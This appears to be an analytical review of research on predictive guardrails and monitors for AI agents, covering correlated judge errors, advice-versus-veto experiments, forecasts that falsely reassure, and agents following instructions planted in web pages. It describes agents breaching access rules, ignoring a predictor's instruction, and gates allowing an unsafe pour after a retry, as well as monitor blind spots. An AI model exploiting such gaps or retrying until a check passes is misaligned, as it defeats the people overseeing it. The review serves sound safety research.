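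*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one test, 71 models answered a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

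Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. This suggests that making a guardrail more capable mainly reduces how often it refuses good work. A guardrail more capable than the agent can still approve mistakes they share.

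*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable, so a developer who looks for a guardrail as capable as the agent may well get one with the same blind spots.

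### How shared errors reduce recall

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

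A guardrail only has to catch what the agent failed to notice, so these correlations matter a great deal. Suppose an agent recognises and drops 90 percent of its harmful ideas, and proposes the other 10 percent because it doesn't realise that they are harmful. If m_a and m_g are the shares of harmful ideas that the agent and the guardrail would each miss, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

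m_a × m_g + ρ × √(m_a(1 − m_a) × m_g(1 − m_g))

Dividing this by m_a gives the share of the agent's harmful proposals that the guardrail misses. The recall figures below are invented, and the correlations above zero are those that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured:

| Guardrail | Recall on all harmful ideas | Error correlation with the agent | Recall on what the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
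| Equally capable, independent errors | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Equally capable, from another company | 90% | 0.56 | 40% |
| Weaker open model | 70% | 0.07 | 60% |

The weaker guardrail catches more of the agent's honest mistakes than the stronger one, because its mistakes differ from the agent's. It would probably also block more harmless actions, and it would be a poor defence against an agent that disguised a plan it knew was harmful. A developer worried about both honest mistakes and disguised plans might use both guardrails.

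These correlations come from choosing between pieces of text, so they may differ for forecasts of harm. The experiment doesn't identify their cause. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the overlap, since good judges would all appear to err on the same mislabelled question. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that random labelling errors made little difference for a group of ten less accurate judges, but a few bad labels would matter more for judges that make few mistakes.

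A predictor of a different kind, such as Scientist AI, might share fewer errors with the agent, but the limited evidence is not encouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and still found correlated errors. It could not separate the possible causes, which included similar training, literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

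Scientist AI's training would differ much more from a language model's, and separating claims from facts might remove errors that language models pick up from people. But this training could not supply facts that nobody has written down. If no record describes how villagers recognise each other in statistics, both the agent and the predictor will lack that knowledge. A pessimistic gate can still block the table, because theories in which neighbours identify the resident keep some weight when there is little evidence against them. The gate does not offer this protection if both systems have concluded from the same misleading records that small tables are safe.

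Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, using answers that people have verified. For a gate, that means testing the predictor on proposals from the agent it will check. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, people would have to examine about 100,000 proposals to find 100 harmful ones, and they would have to repeat much of that work for each new version of the agent.

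## Does a forecast change what an agent does?

A predictor could recognise every harmful proposal and still prevent no harm if the agent never consulted it or went ahead despite its warnings. Researchers can test this by giving agents forecasts and recording what they do. In the most detailed test, Zhao and colleagues ran the same agents with no predictor, with advice and with a veto.

Four language models each acted as the agent in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has office tasks, such as filing a compliance report, with limits on the tools, files and information that each role may use. IS-Bench has household tasks with hazards, such as pouring water next to a power strip. The predictor, usually the same model as the agent, forecast the immediate result of a proposed action and any later dangers, and gave a risk score.

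On office tasks, the safety score starts at 100 and falls each time the agent breaches the limits, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 85 percent of tasks were safe. A separate score measures how much of the work the agent completed.

### Office tasks

| Agent | Safety: no predictor | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no predictor | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
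| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The veto raised safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Advice changed safety by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. The veto reduced completion little or not at all for Qwen and Gemini, but by more than 8 points for GLM and nearly 5 for Terra.

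Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Qwen agent with predictors from two other companies, and measured a new baseline each time. With no predictor, the same agent scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. A two-point change therefore means little, so the effects of advice on Gemini and GLM could be chance, and Gemini's gain from the veto is doubtful. The other three gains from the veto are too large for this variation to explain.

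Advice lowered the Qwen agent's safety with all three predictors, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for this agent. The veto raised safety with all three, by 8.3 points when Qwen was its own predictor, 2.7 with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A predictor from another company might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but any benefit from that was too small to show in these results.

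The veto also required much more computation. An average office task used about 135,000 tokens (short pieces of text, the usual unit for measuring computation) with no predictor, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the veto. The predictor has to reread the history and the rules at every check, and each refusal leads to a new proposal and another check. On household tasks, the veto roughly tripled token use.

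### Household tasks

The main measure on household tasks is *confirmed safe success*, the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal and is known to have passed the safety checks.

| Agent | No predictor | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

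Under the veto, the success rate rose for one agent and fell for three. Qwen's fall amounts to one task, since its percentages fit 37 successes out of 161 without a predictor and 36 with the veto. When Terra could ask the predictor for advice, it never did so on a household task, yet its success rate was 5.5 points lower than without a predictor. Unless the tool's description distracted Terra, that gap is due to chance, and it is larger than two of the three falls under the veto.

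Gemini's gain of nearly 13 points looks too big for chance, but it may come from a change in which tasks were scored, because the measure leaves out unscored tasks. Working back from the published percentages gives 32 safe successes out of 157 scored tasks without a predictor, and 31 out of 94 with the veto. If those counts are right, the veto produced no additional safe successes. The household results are therefore weak evidence in either direction, and the case for the veto in this study rests on the office tasks.

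### Agents that rarely ask

When advice was available on office tasks, the agents consulted the predictor at least once in 25 to 47 percent of runs. After consulting it, their next proposal differed from the one they had submitted about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe was between 0 and 20 percent. A proposal can change without becoming safer, for example when an agent rewrites a report's introduction but leaves the patients' names in.

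Qwen asked in 47 percent of runs and had a correction rate of 12.5 percent. If it asks as often about harmful plans as about others, it would correct very roughly 6 percent of the harmful ones. In the earlier example with 20 harmful drafts, advice prevented 6 leaks, but at Qwen's rates it would prevent about one.

Advice may work better when the agent doesn't have to ask for it. ProbGuard made a careless household robot much safer by putting warnings directly into its instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested only advice that the agent had to request, so their results provide little evidence about automatic warnings.

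Poor forecasts can't fully explain why advice does so little. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a predictor that was never wrong. An agent could test an action in an exact copy of its environment before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes into place and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers measured success, not safety. With the predictor available, average success fell for six models, stayed level for one and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When the researchers required agents to consult the predictor, results got even worse.

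Some models used the predictor far more than others. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B consulted it in 7 percent of tasks. Agents that consulted the predictor more often had lower success rates, although they may simply have consulted it more on tasks they found hard. Many agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulation also uses one of a limited number of steps, so part of the drop in success may come from agents running out of steps.

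Qian and colleagues also found that agents tend to use a predictor to confirm a guess they have already made. If the guess is wrong, a simulation based on it can still seem to support it. This happened mainly with questions about images, where the predictor generated video of whatever the agent described. They suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them, which an agent built from predictions does automatically. For the village table, the agent would ask about each possible version instead of asking whether its finished draft is safe.

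### When a low forecast reassures

A forecast that wrongly gives a low risk can lead the agent to stop checking. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no personal details in the report and no improper use of files, and returned a risk of zero. The agent cited this score and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

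Another agent was preparing an appeal to restore a deleted video. It also received a risk score of zero, along with an instruction to come up with a safer action. It treated the score as permission, ignored the instruction and submitted the original appeal. The benchmark recorded a violation in that run too. In a third case, a zero score reassured an agent that was about to publish something, but the agent had already checked its claims properly and did no harm.

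These are selected cases, so they don't show how often reassurance causes harm. The agents had also prepared their actions before they asked, and might have gone ahead anyway. The harm depends on how much checking the forecast replaces. Suppose an agent that reviews its own work catches a share s of its harmful drafts, and the predictor flags a share r. After a low forecast, the agent skips its own review with probability q. If the two checks make independent errors and the agent heeds every warning, the share of harmful drafts that get through is

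(1 − r) × (1 − s(1 − q))

A low forecast can make an agent less safe than it would be without a predictor, but only if the predictor catches fewer harmful drafts than the agent's own review would. That is quite possible when both are the same model and the predictor has seen less of the work. Suppose the agent's review catches half of its harmful drafts and the predictor flags 40 percent. Without the predictor, 50 percent get through. With it, 30 percent get through if the agent still reviews every draft, but 60 percent do if the agent skips its review whenever the forecast is low. The predictor makes no difference overall if the agent skips two out of three of those reviews. If the predictor flags 80 percent instead, only 20 percent get through even when the agent never reviews anything.

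A reassuring forecast can also lead a gate to allow an unsafe action. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor's output included advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch that strip off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the new forecast still described the strip as live but put the risk below the gate's threshold, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

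The danger was the same on both attempts, and only the forecast had changed. The agent wasn't trying to get around the gate, but trying again created another chance for the predictor to be wrong. A gate could guard against this by upholding the first refusal until something relevant to the danger has changed.

### What a veto takes from a forecast

To find out which part of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts before they reached the gate and the agent. In four of their tests, they deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, scrambled its key words or substituted filler. The gate still received the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky. In a fifth test, *full inversion*, they reversed that judgement, so the gate blocked actions the predictor had classed as safe and allowed those it had classed as risky.

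For the Qwen agent, the results included these:

| Forecast | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | 90.1 | 13.7 |

With an unrelated explanation, the agent was slightly safer than with a normal one but completed much less of its work. The gate still blocked it whenever the predictor flagged a risk, but the agent had no useful information about how to fix the problem. GLM showed a similar pattern when the explanation was missing, unrelated or scrambled, while Gemini became less safe and less productive. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions. That conclusion is fair for the explanations, but the gate kept its original verdict in all four tests, so the tests don't show that a veto would work equally well with a bad predictor.

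Refusing without giving reasons keeps a hostile agent from learning about the gate, but judging by Qwen's results with an unrelated explanation, it might also reduce the work an honest agent completes by about ten points.

The inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score in the table. Gemini's safety score was higher still, at 100, with 4.7 for completion, and GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so a gate that blocks whatever looks safe blocks nearly everything. This raises the safety score because an agent that can't open the medical register can't publish names from it, and an agent loses no safety points for doing nothing.

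A higher safety score alone is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts are good. The change in completion is better evidence. Under the normal veto, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, which would be difficult if the gate blocked actions indiscriminately. GLM gained 10 points of safety and lost 8 of completion, so more of its improvement may come from doing less.

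Alternatively, any refusal may help because it makes the agent think again. To test this, researchers could build a gate that blocks as many actions as the normal one but chooses them at random, and give the agent the same chances to revise. If random refusals raised safety as much as the normal gate does, the forecast would add nothing. Zhao and colleagues did not include this comparison, which would be easy to run.

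### Would better forecasts help?

The predictors in this study had room to improve, especially at forecasting harm several steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the early part of recorded runs and asked whether a particular later action would break a rule. In their example, an agent opens an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version that contains personal identifiers and then confirms that the job is done. Only the third action is harmful. To flag it after seeing only the first, a predictor has to foresee both that the agent will publish the summary and that the identifiers will still be in it.

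For several models, risk recall dropped sharply for steps after the current action. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps. Recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it judged the later step directly. Giving the predictor the full task rules also tended to help.

Weak long-range recall matters less for a gate that checks every action, because the gate checks again when the agent is about to publish, but weak recall matters more when the early step does the damage. *SafePred*, a paper about a predictive guardrail, gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get one project running. The project works, but other services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

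Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents with correct information about the next step in place of a forecast. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked the result against the safety rules and gave that finding to the gate. Only one of the three agents became safer than it was with ordinary forecasts. Gemini's safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion rose slightly, while safety fell marginally for Qwen and GLM.

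Violations remained partly because an action can pass its own check and still contribute to a later violation. A test copy also has limits that a predictor might not. It can show which file the agent would publish, but it contains no neighbours, so someone or something would still have to predict whether they would recognise the one resident in a row of the village table.

### Guardrails that report larger gains

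Several teams that built predictive guardrails report much better results. Zhao's group based its predictor on the design in *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Before an agent clicks or types, a language model forecasts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then checks both forecasts against written policies. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its whole plan, not just the action.

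With GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor, policy compliance rose from 87 to 99 percent on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 55 to 98 percent on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. Task success also rose, from 22 to 35 percent on OS-Harm and from 63 to 98 percent on WASP. Safety and success can improve together under attacks like those in WASP, because an agent that follows the attacker's instructions usually doesn't complete the user's task.

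The gains depended heavily on the predictor. On OS-Harm, the two best predictors raised compliance to 98 or 99 percent. The other four reached 92 to 94 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a guardrail.

The evidence for long-range foresight is also weak. Chen and colleagues report 35 percent success on the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, compared with 23 percent for an unguarded agent. But their other figures imply 25 percent. The guarded agent succeeded in 35 of 100 tasks overall and in 24 of the 56 with immediate risks, which leaves 11 of the 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Compliance on these tasks rose from 41 to 44, but a generic safety prompt achieved the same increase, though with that prompt the agent completed almost no tasks.

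In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, VANGUARD, to write a short forecast of what an agent will do next and then use it to judge whether the run is unsafe. If so, VANGUARD blocks the action rather than leaving the decision to the agent. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17 to 5 percent, with no loss of ordinary work. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans, it fell from 84 to 8 percent.

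To test whether the forecast itself contributes, the researchers also left forecasting out of training. The average success rate of attacks on three benchmarks rose from 7 to 15 percent, and the agent completed 53 percent of ordinary tasks instead of 68 percent. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that forecasting improves a guardrail's decisions. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the true continuation, attacks still succeeded about 5 percent of the time, so most of the remaining failures came from poor judgement rather than poor forecasts.

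VANGUARD's training is hard to reconcile with the idea of a disinterested predictor, because it rewarded forecasts partly for their effect on the step that read them. Half of the reward depended on whether a forecast matched what happened next, and half on whether it led the judging step to the right verdict. Rewarding accuracy alone worked much worse. The judging step is part of the same guardrail, and fixed labels determine the right verdict, so this is very different from rewarding a predictor for changing the world. But LawZero would have to decide whether its rule against rewarding consequences allows this kind of training.

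The predictor in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a small network that, instead of writing forecasts, keeps a numerical summary of the agent's run and updates it with each proposed action. It uses this summary to calculate the risk of immediate harm and the risk that has built up over the run. Each check takes about 0.025 seconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests.

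The designers set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. They record the highest risk score in each run and choose a threshold that only a target share of safe runs would exceed. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 percent, they would list the 99 peak scores in ascending order and use the 95th. On new runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96 percent of unsafe runs and 4 percent of safe ones. It usually intervened several actions before the harm.

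### Why the results differ

On benchmarks it had not trained on, DreamGuard flagged 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs, and its false alarm rate rose to between 10 and 29 percent with the same thresholds. A company that installed such a guardrail for a new kind of work should probably expect results closer to these.

The same researchers tested SafePred on four benchmarks, where it flagged between 15 and 38 percent of unsafe runs. Chen and colleagues had reported that it removed nearly all violations on their own benchmarks. Tests run by rivals can understate a system's performance, and this one measured whether SafePred intervened, not whether its advice led to a better plan. SafePred also relies on written policies prepared for each benchmark. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to attribute any one of these success rates to the guardrail alone.

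The agents and the harms differed too. On WASP, unguarded GPT-4o broke the rules in 45 percent of tasks, so a guardrail had many violations to prevent. Many of those tasks involved an agent abandoning its user's request to follow a stranger's instructions, which a predictor can often detect from the proposed action. Many of the office violations that Zhao's group recorded concern which role may open which file. A predictor can miss those even when it correctly predicts what the action will do.

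Some of the larger gains also come without a full measure of their effect on ordinary work. Xiong and colleagues measured that effect on only one of their four benchmarks, AgentDojo. A guard that blocked everything would have scored perfectly on the other three, just as the inverted gate nearly did. When they gave more weight to helping the judging step, average attack success fell to 3 percent, but the agent completed only 46 percent of its ordinary tasks.

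A forecast's effect may depend most on what receives it. VANGUARD and DreamGuard pass the forecast to a component that is trained to use it and can stop the action. When the forecast is given as advice, it goes to an agent that has not been trained to request or weigh it. Qian and colleagues think training could teach agents to consult a predictor well, for example by rewarding them for questions that reduce their uncertainty. None of these studies tried such training, so the poor results from advice may be due more to today's agents than to a permanent weakness of the arrangement.

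None of these experiments used a predictor like Scientist AI, and most used ordinary language models. DreamGuard's small network perhaps comes closest to having no goals, since it was trained on fixed records of past runs, but it relies on a language model to process them and covers a narrow range of harms. The main study is also a single preprint, and its repeated baselines suggest that many of its smaller differences would not appear again if the experiment were rerun.

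A predictor without goals might flag more harmful actions, and it would have no motive to return a zero for the compliance report, but it would not make GPT-5.6-Terra ask about the kettle. The agents in the experiments were mostly careless or misled by attackers, whereas a predictor's hidden goals would matter most with an agent that was working towards the same harm. Testing this would require a predictor with a known hidden goal, a second predictor trained on the same data but without that goal, and an agent with a reason to exploit the difference.
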